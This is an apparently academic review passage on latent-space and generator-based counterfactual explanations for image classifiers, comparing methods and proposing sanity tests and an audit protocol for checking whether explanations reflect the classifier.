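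But the check tests only whether the intended component changed, and other features may have changed with it. A picture with a wider heart and coarser texture would pass as a heart-width edit. Bender and colleagues saw something similar in pictures of trains, where edits along a component named "tracks" often redrew the whole scene, sometimes leaving no railway car in it.

An edit can also change too little. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) compares two hypothetical methods, one that exposes every spurious correlation a classifier uses and one that can edit only the main feature. A common measure counts how many attributes change and treats fewer as better, so it would score the second method higher even though that method hides the spurious correlations. For example, if the blond-hair classifier uses gender, an edit that changes only the hair gives an incomplete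 explanation.

When a direction changes several attributes at once, that is a reason to run another test. For the blond-hair classifier, this means changing hair colour, gender and make-up separately as well as together, and checking what else changed in each picture. If changing gender alone shifts the score while the hair stays the same, gender belongs in the explanation.

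## Can a latent-space counterfactual be an adversarial example?

A latent-space counterfactual can be an adversarial example. Searching a generator's latent space makes it harder to produce invisible pixel noise, but the search can still find an image that changes the classifier's answer for no reason a person can see. Zaher and colleagues compared five latent search methods on photographs of animals, and all five flipped the classifier's decision at least 92% of the time. For four of the five methods, the resulting images were on average barely closer, or no closer, to real images of the new class than to images of other classes.

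The fifth method, the authors' own, gives much more convincing pictures because it uses a second network to determine which changes are meaningful. This makes the explanations easier to read, but it may hide what the classifier responds to.

### Why a generator was supposed to help

According to Lenkiewicz et al. (2026), this field adopted generative models because it needed meaningful changes instead of pixel noise. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) explain mathematically why these models should help. They assume that realistic images lie close to a thin surface, the data manifold, in the space of possible pixel values. Most directions in pixel space lead off this surface, so following the pixel gradient usually produces noise. Following the gradient in latent space should keep the image on the surface, because the factor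 JJᵀ, which hid the texture cue in the three-cue example, also shrinks changes that the generator cannot produce.

They prove that this works if the generator is well trained. The guarantee is strongest for a normalizing flow, an invertible network that gives every image exactly one latent code, and weaker for autoencoders and GANs. In their tests on faces, edits from "not blond" to "blond" also changed the predictions of simple classifiers not used in the search, while ordinary adversarial examples did not.

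The same hope motivates *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), which steers large pretrained image generators to keep edits consistent with the data manifold the generator has learned.

### Two ways to go wrong

The search can leave the set of realistic images. A generator produces an image for any code, including codes unlike those used in training, so some of its images can be distorted. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, showed this with points scattered over a wavy surface with a hole in the middle. Plain gradient descent in a VAE's latent space strayed from the data. With a normalizing flow, the paths went through the hole, even though flows have the strongest guarantee against this.

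The search can also stay among realistic images and still fool the classifier. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020) does this deliberately, shifting the distribution of latent codes fed to a trained flow until a classifier fails on the resulting images. It presents the realism of the changes as an advantage for the attacker. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* calls its own explanation method, which follows the classifier's gradient through latent space, an "attack".

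Small effects can add up in a latent code much as they do in pixels. Suppose a code has 512 numbers, and changing any one of them by 1 changes the classifier's logit by 0.1. Shifting every number by 0.1 in the direction that increases the logit raises it by 5.12, enough to take a probability from 7% to 93%. The code moves only about 2.3, while two random codes are typically about 32 apart. Whether people would notice the change in the image depends on the generator, and a flexible generator allows more changes that they would miss.

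### What makes an edit adversarial?

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same, since both change the output while changing the input as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples differ because they rely on a poor choice of distance and are images that could not occur in reality. Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier, so a small number of visible changes does not guarantee an explanation. Adversarial images can also occur in reality, since they can still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the printout with a cheap camera.

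Browne and Swift distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by what the changed numbers mean to people. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people understand income, while "This pixel was not red enough" is not, even if it is true.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two differently. An adversarial example must be misclassified, which a counterfactual need not be. A perfect digit classifier would therefore have counterfactuals, such as the 9 that most resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples. A counterfactual must also be the closest input with a different output, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Freiesleben adds that adversarial examples exist for variables people understand, as when a loan applicant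 gets accepted by claiming to own two extra pets.

This definition is clear, but it doesn't separate useful explanations from useless ones. If adding a hospital tag to a healthy patient's X-ray makes the classifier predict disease, the prediction is wrong, so the edited X-ray can count as adversarial even though it is just what an auditor needs to see. Browne and Swift's question of whether people can understand the change is more helpful for judging explanations. But an edit that nobody can interpret may still accurately show what the classifier responds to, such as a faint fur pattern that flips its decision.

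### Four searches and their measures of distance

Zaher and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ones, which differ mainly in what they count as a small change.

Joshi and colleagues introduced REVISE for VAEs in 2019. It minimises the latent version of Wachter and colleagues' objective and measures distance in pixel space. *LeapFactual* warns that such objectives can produce adversarial examples when they weight similarity too heavily.

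Dombrowski and colleagues use plain gradient descent without the distance term. They lower the classification loss ℓ in small steps of size η, recalculating the latent gradient at each step. This method treats all latent steps of the same length alike, although one may barely change the image and another may change it a lot.

Riemannian descent, the method of Pegios and colleagues, takes account of how much the picture changes. In the simplest version, with J for the generator's Jacobian and y′ for the desired class, it replaces the gradient with

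$$r=(J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(g(z)),y'\big),\qquad z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Riemannian descent can make a counterfactual more like an adversarial example. Suppose one latent number controls a cat's ears and another controls a faint fur texture, and that they affect separate pixels. Raising the ear number by 1 changes the pixels by a distance of 10 and lowers the loss by 5. Raising the texture number by 1 changes the pixels by a distance of 1 and lowers the loss by 2. Plain descent moves the two numbers in the ratio 5 to 2, so it mostly changes the ears. Riemannian descent divides each loss reduction by the square of the pixel distance, giving a ratio of 0.05 to 2, so it mostly changes the texture. It seeks the largest fall in loss for a given change in pixels, as many adversarial attacks do.

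The fourth method, RSGD-C, is a variant of Riemannian descent that measures changes in the last-layer features of the classifier being explained instead of in pixels.

Pegios and colleagues used a VAE that estimates its own uncertainty. As an extra safeguard, their formula penalizes paths that enter regions where this uncertainty rises quickly. In the test with the hole, this kept the path near the data. StyleGAN doesn't provide an uncertainty estimate, so Zaher and colleagues left out the penalty. Their results therefore don't show how well the original method, which Pegios and colleagues tested on tables of census and credit data, would work on images.

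### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues call their method Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG). A geodesic is a shortest path on a curved surface. PCG measures path length with a robust network, one trained partly on images altered to make it fail. Small distortions have little effect on such a network's internal features, and distances between those features match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

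A path is a series of latent codes from z₀ to z_T, usually with T = 10. Its energy is

$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_k(g(z_i))-h_k(g(z_{i-1}))\big\rVert^2$$

The program draws the picture for each code, passes it through the robust network and records the features h at K layers. It squares the change in features from each picture to the next and sums the results. The weight w stops large layers from dominating. Squaring favours even steps, since one jump of 10 adds 100 to the sum while ten steps of 1 add only 10.

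The search has two phases:

1. The path starts at the code of the original, say a cat, and ends at the code of a real dog. Both ends stay fixed while 200 steps of gradient descent adjust the codes in between to lower the energy.
2. The dog end becomes free to move. For 300 steps, the program minimises E + λℓ, which pulls this end towards the cat while the classification loss ℓ keeps the classifier's answer at "dog". The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, the program looks along the path for the picture closest to the cat that the classifier already calls a dog, and makes it the new end.

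The final end point is the counterfactual. Increasing λ matters because only 37% of the end points remained in the target class when it was fixed at 0.0001, compared with 95% under the schedule. The choice of starting dog matters less. Results from 15 different starting dogs were, on average, about a fifth as far apart as random pairs of dogs.

Zaher and colleagues' measure adds almost no energy for a change that the robust network doesn't respond to. It therefore doesn't quite do what they write it does, which is to penalise brittle directions, meaning changes that strongly affect an ordinary classifier but mean little to people. An image of a cat with an invisible pattern that makes the classifier label it "dog" would have low energy and low classification loss, so it would be an excellent solution.

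PCG probably avoids this solution because it starts with an end point that the classifier already labels a dog. The classification loss therefore has little to correct at first, and the energy changes the picture only in ways the robust network responds to.

### High flip rates, very different pictures

The main comparison used StyleGAN2 and AFHQ, a collection of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. Besides the flip rate, three of the measures are especially informative, and each relies on a robust network:

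- The semantic margin asks whether a counterfactual resembles the new class. It takes the average distance to the 16 nearest training images from other classes and subtracts the average distance to the 16 nearest from the target class. A positive margin means that the picture is closer to the target class.
- Robust FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance between the counterfactuals and real images of the target class, calculated with robust features (lower is better).
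- Robust LPIPS measures how different each counterfactual looks from its original, and lower means closer.

| Method | Flip rate | Semantic margin | Ordinary FID | Robust FID | Robust LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | −0.48 | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.67 |
| Plain gradient descent | 92% | −0.14 | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.79 |
| Riemannian descent, pixels | 96% | 0.03 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.68 |
| Riemannian descent, classifier features | 94% | 0.05 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.53 |
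| PCG | 95% | 0.74 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.17 |

REVISE has the highest flip rate and the lowest semantic margin, so the flip rate is useless for telling these methods apart.

Zaher and colleagues describe many of the other methods' results as adversarial examples, but most can't be the classic kind, which looks identical to the original. The other methods' robust LPIPS scores are three to five times as high as PCG's, so the pictures changed a lot without resembling the new class. The published examples include an unnaturally long face and a leaf with a strange spike.

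The comparison favours PCG in two ways. All three robust measures use the kind of features PCG was built around, although the semantic margin comes from a different robust network. PCG also initialises its end point at a real dog, while the other searches start at the cat, so some of its result's resemblance to dogs may come from the starting point. Running plain descent from the same dog would show how much the starting point contributes.

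The size of PCG's advantage is also uncertain. A later table in the same paper lists a margin of 0.42 and a robust FID of 7.1 for PCG's default settings, and the paper doesn't explain why these differ from the earlier figures. The ranking seems more reliable, since even the weakest version of PCG in that table, with a margin of 0.26 and a robust FID of 13.8, beats the other four methods.

### Should an explanation leave out brittle cues?

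The argument for filtering is that people have to be able to understand an explanation. Most viewers who see a distorted cat classified as a dog learn only that something is wrong. PCG's pictures show changes to the ears, muzzle and fur that people can name and then test. Freiesleben's definition of a counterfactual explanation also requires that it be presented in a way people can understand.

But brittle cues can be a real part of how a classifier works. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training data that predict the label but that people don't use. If a cat-or-dog classifier relies on such a pattern, a picture with a new muzzle gives the wrong explanation. PCG may even leave the pattern in the picture, because the real dog image at the end of the path contains it and the energy has little effect on features that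 the robust network is not sensitive to. The classifier could then label the picture "dog" because of the pattern, while the viewer thinks the muzzle is the reason.

*LeapFactual* raises the related objection that latent searches tend to stop just past the classifier's boundary, before they reach the true boundary between classes, so a digit that the classifier labels a 6 may lack the features of a real 6. This is a fair objection if the aim is to teach people what a 6 looks like. But someone auditing the classifier wants the digits between the two boundaries, because they show where the classifier is wrong.

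The best evidence that filtering can hide something is an experiment by Zaher and colleagues, who ran plain gradient descent on an ordinary classifier and on a robust one.

| Search | Classifier being explained | Robust FID | Robust LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Ordinary | 39.7 | 0.71 |
| Plain gradient descent | Robust | 16.6 | 0.32 |
| PCG | Ordinary | 9.4 | 0.19 |

With the same search method, the robust classifier produced much more meaningful pictures than the ordinary one, so the ordinary classifier's poor pictures were partly an accurate sign of its brittleness. PCG removes that sign. Its pictures for the ordinary classifier look better than those from plain descent on the robust one, so a viewer might conclude that the ordinary classifier is more sensible.

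With the filter, what counts as meaningful also depends on another model. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that an auxiliary model confounded the counterfactuals from DVCE, an earlier diffusion method. PCG's robust network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and Zaher and colleagues warn that its distances become less meaningful for images unlike its training data. That would be a serious concern for retinal images or chest X-rays, where a tiny deposit can matter more than the overall shape.

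Filtering is reasonable when the goal is to suggest a readable hypothesis about the classifier. For an audit, it would be better to show the filtered and unfiltered results side by side. If PCG produces a convincing dog while plain descent changes the same classifier's output to "dog" with a distorted cat, the auditor learns that the classifier can label an image "dog" even when it doesn't look like one.

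## How can one test whether an explanation comes from the classifier?

Editing a real image gives the strongest evidence that a classifier responds to a particular attribute, because it doesn't involve the generator. The best evidence about an explanation method as a whole comes from testing it on classifiers trained to rely on a known cue. The other tests are mainly useful for rejecting bad explanations, since an explanation can pass them and still show the wrong attribute.

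### Randomise the classifier's weights

If an explanation depends on what a classifier has learned, then destroying that knowledge should change the explanation. Cohen and colleagues tested Latent Shift this way on 40 chest X-rays. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they regenerated the map of pixel importance and calculated its rank correlation with the original map. The correlation is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the maps are unrelated.

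The correlation fell faster for Latent Shift than for any of the three gradient heatmaps. Guided backpropagation still produced a very similar map after much of the network had become random, so its maps probably depend more on the edges in the X-ray than on the classifier.

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. If the generator ties heart width to lung texture, randomising a classifier that uses only texture would still change the edit, so the method would pass even though viewers had been attributing the classifier's decision to heart width. A faster fall in similarity doesn't mean a more accurate map either, since similarity would fall fastest for a map that changed at random every time.

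The test is harder to run on StylEx or on Singla and colleagues' GANs because a new generator must be trained for each classifier. For these methods, the comparison should also include a second generator trained for the intact classifier, to show how much the pictures vary between training runs.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used a random classifier to find a fault in a diffusion method. They guided one diffusion model with seven classifiers, including an AlexNet with random weights, to turn 300 ImageNet photographs into a related class, such as cheetahs into leopards. Random weights contain no information about the classes, so this AlexNet's guidance should not have produced images of the new class. Yet the trained classifiers assigned about a fifth of its images to that class.

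The likely cause was a helper network, a robust classifier. The method follows DVCE, which combines the helper's gradient with the gradient of the classifier being explained. It projects the helper's gradient onto a cone of 30° around the explained classifier's gradient. A random classifier's gradient is almost perpendicular to the helper's, so the result lies on the edge of the cone. A step of length 1 then has a component of about 0.87 (cos 30°) along the random classifier's gradient and 0.5 (sin 30°) along the helper's.

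The table shows what happened when Väth and colleagues removed the helper. "Agreement" is the share of images that the other trained classifiers also put in the new class, averaged over those classifiers.

| Classifier guiding the edit | Flip rate with helper | Agreement with helper | Flip rate without helper | Agreement without helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% | 38% | 98% | 7% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 40% | 83% | 8% |
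| Swin | 90% | 45% | 71% | 12% |
| Random weights | 0% | 19% | 0% | 1% |

Without the helper, AlexNet's decisions flipped almost as often, but the other classifiers hardly ever agreed with the new label. Most of what made these pictures resemble the new class therefore came from the helper, not AlexNet. Running PCG with a random classifier would also be worthwhile, since PCG also uses a robust network and starts its search from a real image of the new class.

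Even without the helper, the random classifier's images had a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.22 from the originals, compared with 0.25 for ConvNeXt's. Much of the visible difference between a photograph and its counterfactual may therefore not depend on what the classifier has learned.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the explained classifier does not assign to the new class. This would remove all of the random classifier's images, but it wouldn't remove the helper's influence from the images that do change a trained classifier's prediction.

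Väth and colleagues point out that an explanation with low agreement may accurately show a classifier relying on features that don't really define the class. High agreement can also mislead, because classifiers trained on the same photographs may rely on the same shortcut.

### Swap the classifier or the generator

Cohen and colleagues compared chest X-ray classifiers using the same autoencoder, and compared longer and shorter codes using the same classifier. Varying both the classifier and the autoencoder in one experiment shows how much each contributes. In the invented example below, each number is the average widening of the heart when the explanation raises the score by the same amount.

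| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Classifier B | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Swapping the classifiers changes the widening by 0.02, while swapping the generators changes it by 0.18, so the widening depends mostly on the generator. Before interpreting the 0.02, one would retrain classifier A from a different random start and measure how much the widening changes.

The table still doesn't show whether the classifiers use heart width. Swapping them will make no difference if both rely on it equally, or if neither does and the generator always widens the heart. Telling these cases apart requires a classifier known not to use heart width, and the surest way to get one is to control what it learns.

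### Plant a cue

In a planted-cue test, researchers train one classifier on data in which an irrelevant cue predicts the label and another on data in which it doesn't. A good explanation method should show the cue for the first classifier but not for the second. *xGEMs* ran this test on hair-colour classifiers, with gender as the cue. In the biased classifier's training data, everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. For blonde women, edits meant to change hair colour also changed apparent gender about ten times as often with the biased classifier as with the balanced one.

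In this experiment, the search altered the background more than the hair to change the biased classifier's answer. Nobody had planted a background cue, so either the classifier had picked one up or the generator had added the change.

Singla and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on a GAN explainer, using a smile classifier trained on smiling men and unsmiling women. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues repeated it in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) with their own method, DiVE, which searches a VAE's latent space. They also estimated how strongly each classifier had linked smiling with gender. The table shows how often each method's edits changed the person's gender. xGEM+ is their version of xGEM with a better autoencoder.

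| Classifier and requested change | Singla and colleagues (GAN) | xGEM+ (VAE) | DiVE (VAE) | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, towards smiling | 12% | 29% | 22% | 75% |
| Biased, towards not smiling | 35% | 33% | 36% | 67% |
| Balanced, towards smiling | 7% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Balanced, towards not smiling | 8% | 15% | 7% | 0% |

All three methods changed gender more often for the biased classifier, but much less often than expected from the estimated bias. The GAN did worst when adding a smile, but this isn't conclusive evidence against it. A classifier that uses both smiles and gender may change its output when only the smile changes, so an explainer that looks for a small edit could leave gender unchanged and still be right.

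The table also helps address the concern that the GAN learned the link between smiling and gender directly from the photographs. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, the GAN trains on the same data as the classifier, but DiVE's generator did not train on the biased data. The difference between DiVE's 36% and 7% is therefore better evidence of something the biased classifier learned.

A classifier's intended cue can also crowd out the planted one. Rodríguez and colleagues call an explanation trivial if it changes only the attribute that the classifier is supposed to predict. To get past these, one version of DiVE measures how sensitive the prediction is to each latent number and then forbids the search from changing the most influential ones:

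$$F_{jj}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y\mid z)}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here p(y | z) is the classifier's probability for class y on the image generated from code z, and a large F means that the latent number z_j strongly influences the classifier's output. For a classifier of perceived age, the best version of DiVE produced non-trivial explanations for 51% of images, compared with 5% for Singla and colleagues' GAN.

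These percentages overstate DiVE's success. An explanation counts as non-trivial when it changes the classifier's prediction but not that of a second classifier, trained on a different task with far more data. An adversarial example would also meet that condition.

One can also retrain the classifier without a cue that appeared in its explanations and check whether the cue still appears. In *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020), a search for counterfactuals of a gender classifier tended to turn men's hair blond and women's hair black. The experimenters then retrained the classifier without any photographs of blonde women. In the example they show of a man, the probability of "male" now fell sharply before his hair turned blond, but his hair still turned blond eventually. The new classifier had no reason to associate blond hair with women, so the blond hair probably came from the generator.

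A method that reveals a planted cue may still miss an unknown one. Experimenters usually plant a strong cue that their generator can reproduce, whereas a real shortcut may be faint or impossible for the generator to reproduce. The planted cue should therefore resemble the suspected one in size, location and strength.

### Make the change in real images

Once an explanation suggests an attribute, the most direct test is to change that attribute in real images. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the laterality markers on X-rays, and Singla and colleagues by painting over pacemakers.

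Editing real photographs can also show how much of a counterfactual's effect comes from the named attribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a counterfactual with larger pupils lowers a classifier's "cat" logit by 3.0 compared with the reconstruction. Enlarging only the pupils in 100 new photographs lowers the logit by 0.9 on average, and equally large edits to other parts of the face lower it by 0.1. Subtracting the 0.1 leaves about 0.8 for the pupils, roughly a quarter of the counterfactual's effect, so most of the effect comes from something else in the generated picture.

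The control edits are important because an editing tool leaves traces, such as a smooth patch or a sharp border, that a classifier may respond to. The test works better for some attributes than for others. A marker is easy to move, but widening a heart shifts the lungs around it, and drawing that shift convincingly may require the kind of generator the test was meant to avoid.

A partial solution is to copy back the original pixels outside the edited region, as the diffusion method ACE does. The latent-space method *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does the same, though an edit to the mouth may still change the skin around it.

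The region CLEAR chooses to edit can also hide cues. CLEAR uses a heatmap to find the most important pixels (5% for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet classes), then keeps only the largest connected patch and adds a margin. If a classifier relied on both eyes and the heatmap marked them as separate patches, the edit would reach only one.

### Remove the generator

Kelly and colleagues avoid these problems by building counterfactuals from the classifier's responses to real images. To change a scan from "healthy" to "diseased", their method first needs the pixels that support each diseased classification in a reference set.

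1. Divide a diseased image into four parts and cover them in different combinations, usually with black.
2. Record which combinations leave the classification unchanged, then subdivide those parts and repeat. Pixels that often appear in the successful combinations receive a high score.
3. Going down this ranking, collect a small set of pixels that is enough for the diseased classification when everything else is covered. This is a sufficient explanation. A complete explanation must also be necessary, meaning that covering those pixels alone changes the classification.
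4. For a new healthy image, find the most similar diseased image and list the brightness values in its explanation.
5. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy image and move each pixel towards the nearest value on the list. If the classification doesn't change, take larger steps or enlarge the rectangle.

The tests used existing classifiers and all the images those classifiers had labelled negative, 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The slices probably come from only about 22 patients, since the test set included a fifth of the 110 patients in the collection.

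A counterfactual counted as a success if it flipped the prediction and stayed within a set distance of the original. With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain slices within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48. It had higher success rates than GANterfactual and the diffusion method MoPaDi when the distance limit was small, but both did better on the skin images when the limit was larger.

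On the brain scans, GANterfactual flipped most predictions, but by two pixel-based measures every counterfactual was further from its original than 99% of pairs of scans were from each other. The counterfactuals were also much closer to one another than the original scans were. GANterfactual had turned different scans into nearly the same picture, which can't explain why the classifier made a particular decision about one patient.

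This looks like a failure of training. Kelly and colleagues used GANterfactual's default settings, which its inventors had chosen for a dataset of almost 15,000 X-rays. The skin dataset has 1,250 images in total, and the brain dataset has 3,929 slices. The result is good evidence that a GAN can collapse on small medical datasets while keeping a high flip rate, but it is weaker evidence about properly tuned GANs.

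The distance criterion also favours Kelly and colleagues' method, which starts with a small patch and stops as soon as the prediction flips. GANterfactual is designed to make the classifier certain of the new class, so it makes larger changes. Kelly and colleagues don't require the images to be realistic, and they leave the question of whether clinicians find them useful to future work.

Even without the generator, the result depends on the reference image, the shape of the rectangle and the use of black to cover pixels, which produces images unlike any the classifier has trained on. Step 4 also keeps the brightness values but discards their arrangement. If a classifier recognises tumours by their outline, the patch may flip the prediction through brightness without showing the outline. The patch is direct evidence that the classifier responds to that change, but the classifier may usually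 recognise disease in another way.

Baia and Cavallaro remove the generator in another way, for classifiers that decide whether a photograph is private. A language model lists what is in the photograph, and the method subtracts the direction for one of those concepts from the photograph's embedding, the list of numbers that the classifier takes as input. If the classifier's decision changes, the concept becomes the explanation. But subtracting "baby" also weakens related concepts such as "one year old", so concepts can be entangled in an embedding much as visible features are in a GAN.

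### What do faithfulness scores measure?

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, try to build faithfulness into the generator. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier's own last-layer features as the latent code. In that space, the boundary between two classes is flat, so one can calculate exactly where the features would have to move to change the answer. With z for the original features, and w and b for the difference between the two classes' weights and biases, the path is

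$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{w^\top z+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

At k = 0.5 the features reach the boundary, and at k = 1 they reach the mirror image of the starting point, where the scores of the two classes are swapped. (The published formula omits one division by the length of w.) A generator G, trained with a discriminator, then produces a picture for each point on the path.

Mirror-CFE measures faithfulness by passing the picture back through the classifier. With F for the classifier's feature layers and σ for its final step, which turns features into probabilities, the two errors are

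$$\lVert z_k-F(G(z_k))\rVert\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lvert\sigma(z_k)-\sigma(F(G(z_k)))\rvert$$

The average error in probability was between 0.014 and 0.024 on three collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and blood cells), so the pictures have nearly the intended effect on the classifier. Chowdhury and colleagues report these errors only for their own method, because the other methods don't specify which features a counterfactual should have.

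Small errors don't show that a person will identify the right cause, because many pictures can produce the same features. These can include pictures with an extra change that the classifier ignores or a faint pattern that people overlook. Chowdhury and colleagues describe several of Mirror-CFE's pictures from just past the boundary as adversarial examples.

To detect counterfactuals that rely on an invisible pattern, one can blur each image slightly and classify it again. Blurring should destroy such a pattern but leave a meaningful change intact. The table gives the share of images classified as the new class before and after blurring. ExpGAN trains a GAN to change the classifier's prediction, C3LT moves through the latent space of an existing generator, and PGD is a standard adversarial attack on the pixels.

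| Method | Digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% → 74% | 100% → 88% | 99% → 99% |
| ExpGAN | 100% → 61% | 99% → 82% | 60% → 50% |
| C3LT | 100% → 79% | 100% → 87% | 99% → 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 100% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |

Mirror-CFE does best, but the results for PGD, a deliberate attack, suggest that the test is unreliable. PGD's pictures survived blurring more often than ExpGAN's on digits, and almost every time on blood cells. The blood-cell picture that Chowdhury and colleagues call adversarial also belongs to a set in which 99% survived. Blurring can also wrongly count against an explanation by removing a fine texture that the classifier uses. A large drop is still a reason for suspicion, but the lack of one is little evidence that an explanation comes from the classifier.

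### Are newer generators more faithful?

Newer generators make better pictures. Zeng and colleagues compared methods on faces edited to add or remove a smile. CLEAR uses flow matching, which trains a network to transform random noise into realistic images along smooth paths. STEEX, an older method, uses a GAN.

| Method | Generator | Fréchet Inception Distance | Still the same person | COUT | Flip rate |
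|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | VAE | 107.0 | 36% | – | – |
| STEEX | GAN | 21.9 | 98% | – | – |
| DiME | Diffusion | 18.1 | 97% | 0.65 | 97.0% |
| ECED | Latent diffusion | 7.6 | 100% | 0.84 | – |
| CLEAR | Latent flow matching | 2.2 | 100% | 0.65 | 99.6% |

Copying original pixels improves CLEAR's Fréchet Inception Distance, which rises to 3.5 without that step but is still far better than the GAN's.

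COUT comes closest to measuring how the classifier responds. It copies the changed pixels into the original image in stages, largest changes first, and records how quickly the score moves from the old class to the new one. CLEAR produces more realistic images than the much older DiME but scores no better on COUT. A high COUT would show that the most heavily changed pixels affect the score, but not which visible attribute in those pixels is responsible.

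One of CLEAR's improvements may hide faults in a classifier. When the classifier's gradient opposes the direction the generator is moving, CLEAR weakens the opposing part, because following it fully makes the pictures less natural. On average it keeps 83% to 89% of that part. But the two may conflict where the classifier responds to something unnatural, which an auditor would want to see.

*LeapFactual* also uses flow matching. In its test on handwritten digits, 99% of its counterfactuals received the requested label, compared with 94% for a generator conditioned on the classifier's output and 83% for a search through a VAE's latent space. It also preserved more of the original handwriting, as measured by properties such as stroke thickness and slant. However, a method could do well on both success and similarity while changing the wrong attribute.

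A second experiment shows that the usefulness of counterfactuals can differ from their faithfulness. The researchers trained a galaxy classifier on a fifth of the available images, then added counterfactuals to its training data, labelled with the class they were meant to show. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while "reliable" ones, which the method pushes further into the new class, raised it to 82.4%.

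The ordinary counterfactuals probably harmed training because they lay near the weak classifier's boundary, where it mislabeled some of them. An audit is meant to find those mistakes, so counterfactuals that are more useful as training images may be worse explanations of the classifier.

Comparisons between GANs and newer generators do not always separate the two. *LeapFactual* edited faces by running its flow-matching model inside the latent space of StyleGAN3, so a GAN still generated the images and limited what they could show.

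### A protocol for one explanation

A researcher who has found that larger pupils seem to lower a "cat" score could proceed as follows.

1. Record the classifier's logits for the original, the reconstruction and the counterfactual. If the reconstruction gap is as large as the effect of the edit, try another generator first.
2. Repeat the method with a randomly initialised classifier, keeping any shared generator and helper networks the same. If the pupils still grow, the classifier's training can't be the reason.
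3. Repeat it with a second generator, and with a second copy of the classifier trained from a different random start.
4. Train classifiers on data in which pupil size predicts the label strongly, weakly or not at all. Check that the method shows the pupils changing in the first two cases and not in the third.
5. Ask people who don't know the hypothesis to list everything that changes in the pictures, not just the most prominent change.
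6. In new, real photographs, change the pupils alone, then each of the other listed attributes alone. Include control edits of the same size elsewhere in the image.
7. Report how much of the counterfactual's effect the pupil edit reproduces, and describe the remainder as unexplained.
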